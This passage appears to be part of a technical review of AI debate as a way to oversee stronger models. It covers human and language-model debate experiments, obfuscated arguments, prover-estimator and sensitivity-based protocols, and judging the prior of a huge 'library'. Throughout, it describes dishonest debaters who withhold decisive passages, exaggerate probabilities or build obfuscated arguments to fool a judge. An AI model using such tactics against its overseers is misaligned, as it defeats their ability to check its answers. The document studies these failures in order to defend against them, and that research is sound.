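The players had to commit to an answer at the start, which helped the honest player a great deal. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge believed any wrong digit, and the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't prove that a 5 wasn't an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. Debaters over a library can't quote a missing passage either, so it helps to let one claim that a passage doesn't exist and challenge the other to produce it.

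The first tests with people and written texts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words. The story was only partly hidden, since the workers could look at it. Short extracts chosen by writers who knew the story made the workers more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

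Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

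Most later studies hide the source completely from the judge and compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this judge is in the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which tests the judge more harshly than most real advice would.

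Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge couldn't see the story, and the debaters could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the decisive passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge stopped too early, for example after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

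When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Stronger models changed the result within a few months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The table shows how often judges in the two studies answered correctly. Guessing would be right half the time in both.

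| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

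Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, and found that AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is encouraging for debate, which needs to keep working as models improve. These models had been trained to be helpful and honest, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a model more practised at lying could do.

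### How much of the benefit comes from the quotations

Khan and colleagues tried the debates with only quotations, with only arguments, and with both. AI judges were least accurate with only arguments, because a liar could invent a different story. They were most accurate with only quotations, so the debaters' own words helped the liar more than the honest debater. Extra rounds of debate didn't make the judges more accurate.

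In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found much the same on more tasks. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their judges were the same model or weaker. On the three of nine tasks that hid an article from the judge, debate beat consultancy, and for all but the weakest judge it also beat answering without the article. Giving the judge the article worked better still, even for weak judges. On the six tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that checked quotations, more than the arguing, may account for most of the earlier gains with hidden stories. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise think that some of those gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

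Another comparison, from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of having them answer each other. It used models that learned to debate by playing against themselves. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers separately, and 65.7% with a debate. So a little over half of debate's gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, two separate consultants did as well as a debate.

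These experiments are good evidence that two opponents with checked quotations can inform a judge who can't read a text. They are much weaker evidence about following one path through a tree, because the judges read and weighed the whole exchange, and one or two rounds were usually enough. Alice's second reply decided the invented debate, and the counting example needed about ten rounds. Forecasts also can't rely on quotations alone, because somebody has to explain how the base rate and the overlapping risks combine into 31%.

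The hidden-story studies used models that are now old, and newer studies have changed the setting more than the length of the source. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o debaters argued over whether factual claims were true, citing reference sources the researchers gave them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden source. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy didn't help and results for AI judges were mixed. Because people started with beliefs about the topics, many of them wrong, the study is relevant to the worry that judges can't set their beliefs aside, but it doesn't test whether debaters can handle a source the size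 of a library.

### A hidden story and a hidden library

A hidden story is a reasonable model of a library in some respects. The judge can't read either one, depends on what the debaters choose to quote, and has to take the contents as given. Taking the contents as given is easier with a story, because nobody has prior beliefs about an invented spaceship, whereas a judge in the hospital example would probably have opinions about heart failure. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

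The most obvious difference is size. A debate that revealed 3.5% of a story showed the judge roughly 170 words, which would be about one part in six billion of a trillion-word library. The debaters had also read the whole story, whereas debaters over a library would have to search for passages and could miss the one that mattered. Recursive language models can now search texts more than a thousand times as long as these stories, so finding passages may be less of an obstacle than in 2024. But those models were searching for an answer, with no opponent to hide a passage from.

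A person wrote each story, and it makes sense as a whole, so the rest of the story limits what a quoted sentence about a character can mean. A library that a search assembled to fit past data, however, may contradict itself. Two debaters could then each quote passages that support their forecasts, and no further passage would settle the matter.

The experimenters also knew the answers. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer, and told judges to choose the answer the question's author had marked as correct. Nobody has such an answer key for a library. Even when the outcome of a past question is known, it doesn't show who should have won the debate. For example, if the patient with a 31% forecast comes back, Alice's forecast is still the one that follows from the library.

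Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to subjects with far more evidence, such as scientific questions that debaters would argue by citing published research. A library that no one can read is an extreme case, and some of its evidence may lie in slow trends that no short quotation can show.

### From a verdict to a probability

A hospital needs a number, but the judge only picks a winner. The simplest solution is for the debaters to propose numbers, as Alice and Bob did, and for the judge to decide which one the library supports better. But few judges could choose between 31% and 32%. A losing debater might also gamble on a wild argument, since a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores might reduce this gambling. The judge could give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the opposite, so that a forecast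 slightly off would lower a debater's score only slightly.

Another approach is for one debater to argue that the patient will return and the other that the patient won't, while the judge reports a probability. Michael and colleagues built their experiment this way. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and, at the end, received this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Like the Brier score, the logarithm rewards judges for saying what they believe. A judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by saying 70% and −1.35 by saying 95%, before the penalty for extra rounds. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer.

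The judges' probabilities were much less impressive than their verdicts. In debates between people, their average score was −0.89, compared with the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. In the consultancies and the AI debates, they scored below −1. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were better calibrated and tended to be underconfident. AI judges were overconfident, and sometimes reversed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, despite being more than 98% sure both times.

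These probabilities also differ from forecasts. The judges were unsure about a fact the story had already settled, so a perfect debate would have moved them to 0 or 100%, but a perfect debate about the patient should leave the judge at 31%. A judge used to picking the better argument might hear a strong case that most such patients stay home and say 5%.

Rewarding the judge based on what happened to the patient would correct this habit, but on past questions it would also reward judges who already know the outcomes.

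A third scheme, which is hypothetical and untested, uses only yes-or-no verdicts. The debaters first argue over whether the chance is above 50%, given the library. If the judge says no, they argue over 25%, and each later debate halves the remaining range. Seven debates narrow the forecast to within one percentage point. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven verdicts will be right only 48% of the time. A late error barely matters, because it might only change the forecast from 31% to 32%. But a mistaken yes in the first debate would put the forecast above 50%, and the later debates couldn't bring it back down.

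A forecast usually depends on many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater state its confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence is overstated. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they aren't sure it works in general.

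Independent risks are the easy case, because their effects on the log odds add up. This fails for overlapping risks, such as the two in the invented debate, and a judge who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong with either.

Simulations are harder still. Some of the medical models described earlier forecast by generating a patient's future event by event. If each day fully determined the next, debaters could settle a dispute about a 30-day simulation by repeatedly halving it until they disagreed about a single day. When chance is involved, a dishonest debater can pick unlikely outcomes that favor their side. Ten unlucky events that each had a 10% chance would look plausible individually, but the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. An honest debater could sometimes expose this by pointing to a total that chance would rarely produce, but Irving and colleagues doubted that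 such a total always exists. They left the problem open in 2018, and theorists have since worked on debates about systems that involve chance.

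## Arguments too large for either debater to check

In the debate over the heart failure patient, Alice won because she knew which sentence Bob had left out. She would have been stuck against an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters can build such arguments on purpose.

### What happened in the human debates

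Barnes and Christiano held debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, in front of judges who found the problems hard. To qualify, a judge had to get full marks on a short critical reasoning test and answer at least one easy physics question incorrectly.

In these debates, the researchers found several ways to win with a wrong answer and changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and continue with only one of those claims. Others used an ambiguous word and decided later what it had meant, so the rules let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that word. Debaters could also gain by exaggerating probabilities. If the honest figure is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98 times out of 100, so the researchers stopped counting wins and scored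 the probabilities instead.

Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. But they published no win rates, and a reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates are therefore good evidence that people can construct such arguments, but they don't show how often the arguments would succeed.

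In a simpler case from cryptography, a fast test can prove that a huge number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can pick some value X and argue that the number has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor, which nobody can do for a large enough number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the test is easy and factoring is hard. They found it much harder to explain why an argument in physics looked suspicious. An expert may only have a feeling, from solving many problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't.

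### One false claim among 1,024

Suppose Alice is defending a false conclusion. She splits it into two claims that together imply it, chosen so that exactly one is false and nobody can tell which. Then she splits each of those into two claims that together imply it. Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show that she can continue like this for as long as she likes, provided she keeps finding statements that seem equally likely to be true or false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

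Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but he has to admit that any one claim is 99.9% likely to be true. If he can challenge only one claim, he picks the false one in 1 out of 1,024 debates. A judge who checks ten claims at random finds nothing wrong 99% of the time.

Suppose instead that Alice's argument is sound and Bob is the liar. He says there must be a mistake somewhere, though he can't say where. The judge hears almost the same debate as before. A judge who thought both situations equally likely, then checked ten claims and found no error, should put the chance that Alice is honest at 50.2%. To have a 95% chance of finding the error if there is one, the judge would have to check 973 claims, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

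Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal when it is wrong. Either the argument must be small enough for people to find a single error, or it must be wrong only if it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

A forecast from the library can have this problem because it may rest on thousands of claims about what the library contains. In an invented example, Alice forecasts a 5% chance that the heart failure patient returns and supports it with 5,000 claims that particular features of the case don't raise the risk. Bob has learned from the records of many similar patients that about 31% is right. This pattern in the data gives him good reason to reject 5%, but he can't tell from it which of the 5,000 claims is false.

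Barnes and Christiano had hoped that learning the prior would help with knowledge of this kind. Bob can quote the pattern he learned if the library contains it, unless it is spread over too many passages.

Amplification has the same weakness. An overseer may split a question into parts that the assistants don't know how to answer. According to a reply posted below Barnes and Christiano's report, people can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

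### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to keep arguments small enough for both debaters to check completely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol that uses the cross-examination described earlier without relying on all-powerful debaters. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

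Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. People may disagree about that, so she also predicts that 75% of them would see the flaw. If Bob objects, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Many small errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The guarantee therefore requires that if no prediction is off by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings needed for the disputed step grows with the square of K. For K = 1, the published formulas require about 20 million, though a real debate could probably work with far fewer.

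For the library, the length of the written argument matters most. Suppose a forecast uses 5,000 claims and a debater can verify each by opening ten pages. At a hundredth of a cent per page, the price assumed earlier, Bob can check every claim for $5 and find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. But if each claim is that the library contains no exception to some rule, and checking it means searching a million pages, then checking all 5,000 costs $500,000.

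*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a harder case. A model may have learned shortcuts that let it answer in a few steps, while an argument that people could follow would be about as long as the model's training data, which is too long to write out. Alice could write only the short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes, but Bob would have to know which step to dispute, so the obfuscated argument would work again.

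The post also discusses how Bob could test whether Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably couldn't answer the original question either. Bob needs test questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he already knows, but he can't produce them for some problems in cryptography.

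### Making Alice find the mistake

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced, lets Alice expand only part of her argument and no longer requires Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the revised version:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
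2. Alice splits the question into a few claims that together support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues with that claim. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities for its parts don't fit the one he gave for the whole, and she has correctly said which way he was wrong.
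6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob was off.

Obfuscation now helps Alice very little. Suppose she splits the question into ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by about one point. She can't do better without knowing where the error is.

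An honest Alice who knows all the answers can pick the claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. If Bob keeps misreporting, the human judgement at the end exposes him, and if he switches to honest probabilities partway through, they conflict with his earlier ones. The rewards grow from level to level, so Alice gains more when Bob is caught than she lost at all the earlier levels combined.

Bob's way of spreading doubt also works against some true arguments. If Alice makes ten true claims and her conclusion depends on all of them, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each of his probabilities is off by only 10 points, yet together they imply that her conclusion is certainly false. The judge can't tell her true argument from an obfuscated one, so Alice loses despite being right.

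The guarantee therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Here ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10.

A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies is sturdier. Suppose six out of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the nine find this. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn it. To imply that the conclusion is certainly false, Bob has to give the six studies an average chance of at least one in three of being wrong. If Alice knows that all six are sound, she can win a good deal by challenging one of his numbers. In this example, ρ is 3.

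Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every claim in it, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering as many questions correctly as possible. Only the first result requires stable arguments, so the protocol rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones.

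The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each split. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

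### Choosing which claim to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. Alice splits her answer into claims and says which are true, and both sides use an agreed rule to combine them, such as a majority vote. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the claims. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that claim. After the last split, a person judges the claim that remains.

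Bob calculates a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. A block is any set of claims that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each claim a weight so that every block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. This total is ρ, and he picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

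Among the nine studies, any two of the six favourable ones form a block. Bob gives each of the six a weight of ½, for a total of 3. If the conclusion is wrong, at least two of the six are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If only five of the nine had been favourable, a single error would overturn the majority, so each of the five would need a weight of 1, and ρ would be 5.

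Bob doesn't have to know whether any claim is true. He only has to understand how the claims fit together. If Alice's answer is wrong, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρᵈ after d levels. With three levels of nine claims each, there are 729 claims at the bottom:

| How the nine claims combine at each level | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a wrong answer | Debates for a 95% chance |
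|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with six in favour | 3 | at least 1 in 27 | 80 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | at least 1 in 729 | 2,183 |

For the majority, 80 debates with one human judgement each take much less work than checking 729 claims. If all nine claims must be true, checking everything would take less work than the debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. To be right at least 90% of the time about the majority tree, Bob and the judge together need at least 22 checks. When every claim must be true, they need at least 584. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Obfuscation therefore looks more like a limit on what debate can do with fragile arguments than a flaw in the early rules. Changing the rules again won't remove it unless someone finds a way to use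 information beyond the human judgements asked for.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, and each side's best strategy is to follow the rules, whatever the other does. That should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Neither paper tests its protocol with language models.

If arguments have to be robust anyway, one AI might be enough, without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single untrusted AI proves to a checker that it carried out a computation correctly, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If the result can survive errors in 5% of them, the checker needs on the order of 20 spot checks, however many judgements the computation used. Chen and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable, since people make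 mistakes, and suggest meeting it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But the AI and the checker have to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split a claim during the debate.

### Little to read, much to search

The 2026 work on debate query complexity seems at first to contradict these limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. This number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a question a million bits long, the judge has to read only around 20 bits, and no fewer if the answer depends on every bit. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read barely reduces the number.

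By the same rule, a question whose answer depended on every bit of a trillion-word library would require the judge to read at least 46 bits, which is less than it takes to store ten letters. But this count doesn't include the work Bob must do to find the step to dispute. If he can't find it, it doesn't help that the judge has little to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether real language models come close to the theoretical figures.

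### Which forecasts are stable

These results concern conclusions that are either true or false, so applying them to a forecast means first restating it as a true-or-false claim, such as "the patient's chance of returning is above 25%". The claim's sensitivity then depends on the threshold as well as the evidence.

Suppose the library gives a base rate of 20%, which nobody disputes, and lists 50 small risk factors that apply to this patient. Each multiplies the odds by about 1.012, and together they raise the forecast to 31%. The first three rows of the table show how many of the 50 claims would have to be false to overturn different conclusions. The other rows show two different kinds of forecast.

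| Conclusion | Claims it uses | Errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance is above 25% | 50 | 26 | 1.9 |
| The chance is above 30% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| The chance is above 31% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| A bill will pass because one named senator will vote for it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None of 5,000 possible exceptions applies to the patient | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

A few wrong claims about 50 small risk factors would barely affect the conclusion that the chance is above 25%. But they could overturn the conclusion that it is above 31%, because the forecast is only just above that threshold. Debate can therefore support a rough forecast much more easily than a precise one. This is a problem for the scheme in the previous section that narrows a forecast through repeated yes-or-no debates, because the last few debates would always be about thresholds close to the answer.

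The forecast about the bill depends on one claim but isn't fragile in this sense, because everyone knows which claim matters and Bob checks it. The 5,000 exceptions are dangerous because any one of them could overturn the conclusion and nobody knows which to check. Many forecasts have this problem. The 31% forecast for the heart failure patient, for example, would be wrong if another passage described a further exception. Long causal chains have the same structure, so a forecast that an epidemic will reach a city through 40 successive steps has a ρ of 40 if every step is necessary.

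To tell these cases apart, a practitioner can start by writing down the rule that combines the claims. If all the claims that matter count equally, ρ is their number divided by the number of errors needed to overturn the conclusion. If they count unequally, a computer can find the weights with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total under constraints. This is easy for ten claims, which have at most 1,023 possible blocks, but 50 claims can have about 10¹⁵. Larger arguments therefore need a simple rule or a split into smaller groups. Each extra level of splitting multiplies the number of debates by ρ. With a ρ of 10 and three levels, a debate might catch a wrong answer only once in 1,000 tries.

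Many arguments in prose have no explicit rule. For these, the practitioner could tell the reader model that one claim is false, ask for a new forecast, and repeat this for every claim. If the conclusion changes for thousands of different claims, the argument is fragile. But a conclusion that never changes in this test can still be fragile. If any two errors among 5,000 claims would overturn it, ρ is still 2,500, and changing one claim at a time wouldn't reveal this. Marking random groups of claims false would help, but it could miss a rare combination.

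A low reward during training is another warning sign. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can calculate the average reward an honest prover with stable arguments should earn. If Alice earns less, she may be answering incorrectly or relying on arguments that are unstable or that she can't back up.

Some fragile parts of an argument don't need a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software verify mathematical claims and leaving uncertain evidence to the debaters. In the hospital example, a program could multiply the 50 factors, leaving the debaters to argue only about whether each one applies. The program couldn't establish that none of 5,000 exceptions applies, because someone has to interpret each passage. For that claim, the hospital would have to pay for a full search or accept a forecast that debate can't verify.

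## Judging whether the whole library is believable

Four passages were enough to forecast the heart failure patient's chance of readmission. Choosing the library requires judging far more text, because the score that the search maximises includes Prior(Z), the prior of the whole library. A false claim on a page that nobody opens does no harm to the patient's forecast, but Prior(Z) still covers that page and its connections to two billion others.

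### A thousand claims at 99%

Taken literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that every claim in the library is true. Suppose a short library makes 1,000 independent claims and people think each is 99% likely. The probability that all of them are true is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

An excellent library of 1,000 claims, with about ten expected mistakes, has a 1 in 23,000 chance of being entirely correct. If one claim is certainly false, for instance because it contradicts itself, that chance is zero, however good the other 999 are.

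A tiny number is a problem because it doesn't shrink every library's score equally, and the search compares libraries with each other. Each extra claim at 99% lowers the score by 0.01. If no past question needs a claim, deleting it raises the score, even if the claim is true and people will need it for the new questions.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If all 1,000 restated a single fact, they would be true or false together, and the probability that all are true would be 99%. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace this problem to George Boole, who asked in 1854 what we can infer about a combination of events from the probability of each. The chance that at least one claim is false is at least the largest single chance of error and at most the sum of them all. For 50 claims with a 1% chance of error each,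 it is between 1% and 50%, so the probability that all 50 are true is between 50% and 99%. For 1,000 such claims, the sum is more than 100%, so the probability that all are true could be anything from 0 to 99%.

### Asking only about changes

Barnes had people compare two libraries instead of giving each an absolute number. With a library too large to read, assisted people would judge only whether a change makes it more or less believable. If the search rewrites one sentence about a drug, the rest of the library stays the same, so most of the total cancels out in the comparison.

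When people compare two versions of the library that differ by one sentence, the rest of the library cancels completely only if it has nothing to do with that sentence. Otherwise people have to judge how likely the new sentence is given all the others, and a sentence that conflicts with it may be a billion pages away. Small oversights also add up. If people miss a loss of 0.01 in natural log probability with each change they accept, then after 1,000 changes the library's estimated log probability is too high by 10, a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

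The search also needs a measure of how much less believable a change makes the library, because it has to weigh that loss against a better fit to the past. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* proposes learning this from people's comparisons, as developers do when they train models on human preferences. Those methods usually infer a large gap between two options when nearly everyone prefers the same one. That inference could be badly wrong here, because anyone who thinks it through will agree that adding a claim that is 99% likely to be true makes the library slightly less likely to be entirely true, even though the gap is only 0.01.

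### Beliefs instead of assertions

*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) contains notes by Irving, his discussion with Rohin Shah, and separate comments by Evan Hubinger. Shah and Hubinger are also AI safety researchers. Irving suggests attaching a probability to each claim so the library can include claims it would be wrong to assert outright. He adds that whether "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" is true depends on what "fluffy" means, so people would also need a way to ask the model about its terms.

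With probabilities attached, the library becomes a spread of beliefs about the world, which is what Christiano intended. Barnes made the same point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP (2021): the search should return the best distribution over ways the world might be, and a single best guess was never the aim. Prior(Z) then stops being the probability that a list of statements is true and becomes the penalty mentioned earlier, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the library's beliefs and the ones people started with:

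KL(Z ‖ prior) = Σ Z(h) × ln(Z(h) / prior(h))

The sum is over every way the world might be, h, where prior(h) is the probability people initially gave h and Z(h) is the probability the library assigns to it. The search subtracts this penalty from the fit. The table shows the penalty for 1,000 independent claims that people initially thought were each 99% likely.

| What the library does | Penalty |
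|---|---|
| Leaves every claim at 99% | 0 |
| Lowers one claim to 50% | 1.6 |
| Raises every claim to 99.9% | 6.7 |
| Asserts every claim as certain | 10.1 |

The last row repeats the literal reading, since ln(0.00004) is about −10.1. But a library's claims no longer have to be stated with certainty. Claims that the library does not change carry no penalty, so the search no longer favors deleting them.

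The penalty is also milder for surprising claims. If people give a claim a one in a million chance, a library that asserts it gets a penalty of 13.8, and one that gives it a 10% chance gets a penalty of 1.1. Only a claim that people give zero probability still rules out a library, because the penalty is infinite if the library gives that claim any chance. People would therefore have to reserve zero for outright contradictions.

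The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem of dependence, though. For 1,000 claims, h ranges over every combination of true and false, about 10³⁰¹ in all. Adding up a separate penalty for each claim is a valid shortcut only if the claims are independent. Suppose the library raises four sentences from 90% to 99%, and all four are ways of writing that huskies look like wolves. The penalty should be about 0.07, because only one belief has changed, but counting the sentences separately gives 0.29.

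### Debating the total

Christiano hoped that amplification or debate could produce both Prior(Z) and the forecasts. Barnes described one version on AXRP, in which a debater points to part of the library and argues that it is unreasonable, so the prior should be lower. Shah sketched a more systematic version in his discussion with Irving. For example, Alice gives the library a probability of 10⁻³⁰. She splits the text into halves and assigns 10⁻¹³ to the first, and 10⁻¹⁷ to the second if the first is true. Bob puts the total at 10⁻²⁴ because he thinks the second half deserves 10⁻¹¹. They then split the second half, and keep splitting whichever half they disagree about until they reach a single sentence. For a trillion-word library with 20 words per sentence, this takes about 36 rounds.

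The multiplication is sound, because the probability that both halves are true always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The difficulty comes at the end, when the judge has to decide how likely a sentence is given all the rest of the library. Shah imagined Alice arguing that "a husky is a type of dog" is 99% likely by itself and that nothing else in the text changes this much. Her second claim is about two billion pages, and Bob can refute it by quoting a passage that does matter, if he knows of one.

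Irving objected that the judge sees only one or two sentences at the end of such a debate, so the protocol seems to assume that judgements about pairs of sentences are enough to judge the whole library. Shah thought this was ordinary debate with a large source to quote from, and that if debate failed here, it should fail for ordinary questions too. Irving disagreed because a judge might be able to settle some questions but not others. Neither knew what a full transcript would look like, which Irving took as some evidence that no workable protocol exists, or at least that finding one will take effort.

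Judging the library can also require fine precision. If the library in Shah's example had 1,000 claims, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ for the whole library would mean an average of 93.3% per claim, and 10⁻²⁴ would mean 94.6%. Debaters who disagree about one absurd sentence can find it by repeatedly halving the text. But if their disagreement is spread evenly, they end up asking a person to choose between 93.3% and 94.6% for a single claim, even though their probabilities for the whole library differ by a factor of a million.

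The protocols that resist obfuscated arguments don't help much, because they require conclusions that would still hold despite a few errors. A single false claim makes "Every claim in the library is true" false, so for 1,000 claims its ρ is 1,000. The first version of prover-estimator debate also had an error involving dependence. Its definition of stability limited how much each claim's probability conditional on other claims could change, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to limit how much each claim's probability by itself could change instead.

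### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving thinks people judge books and long reports by reducing them to a few statements whose connections they can think through. This suggests that if each claim in the library depended on only a few others, people could judge small groups of claims and combine the results.

Irving's counterexample to this is a long series of sentences, each slightly different from the last. It starts with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", changes "looks quite like" to "is very similar to", then "large" to "big", and eventually reaches "Tomatoes are usually red". If each sentence is 90% likely, the probability that the first four are all true is about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. The probability that a husky sentence and the tomato sentence are both true is only about 81%, because they are unrelated.

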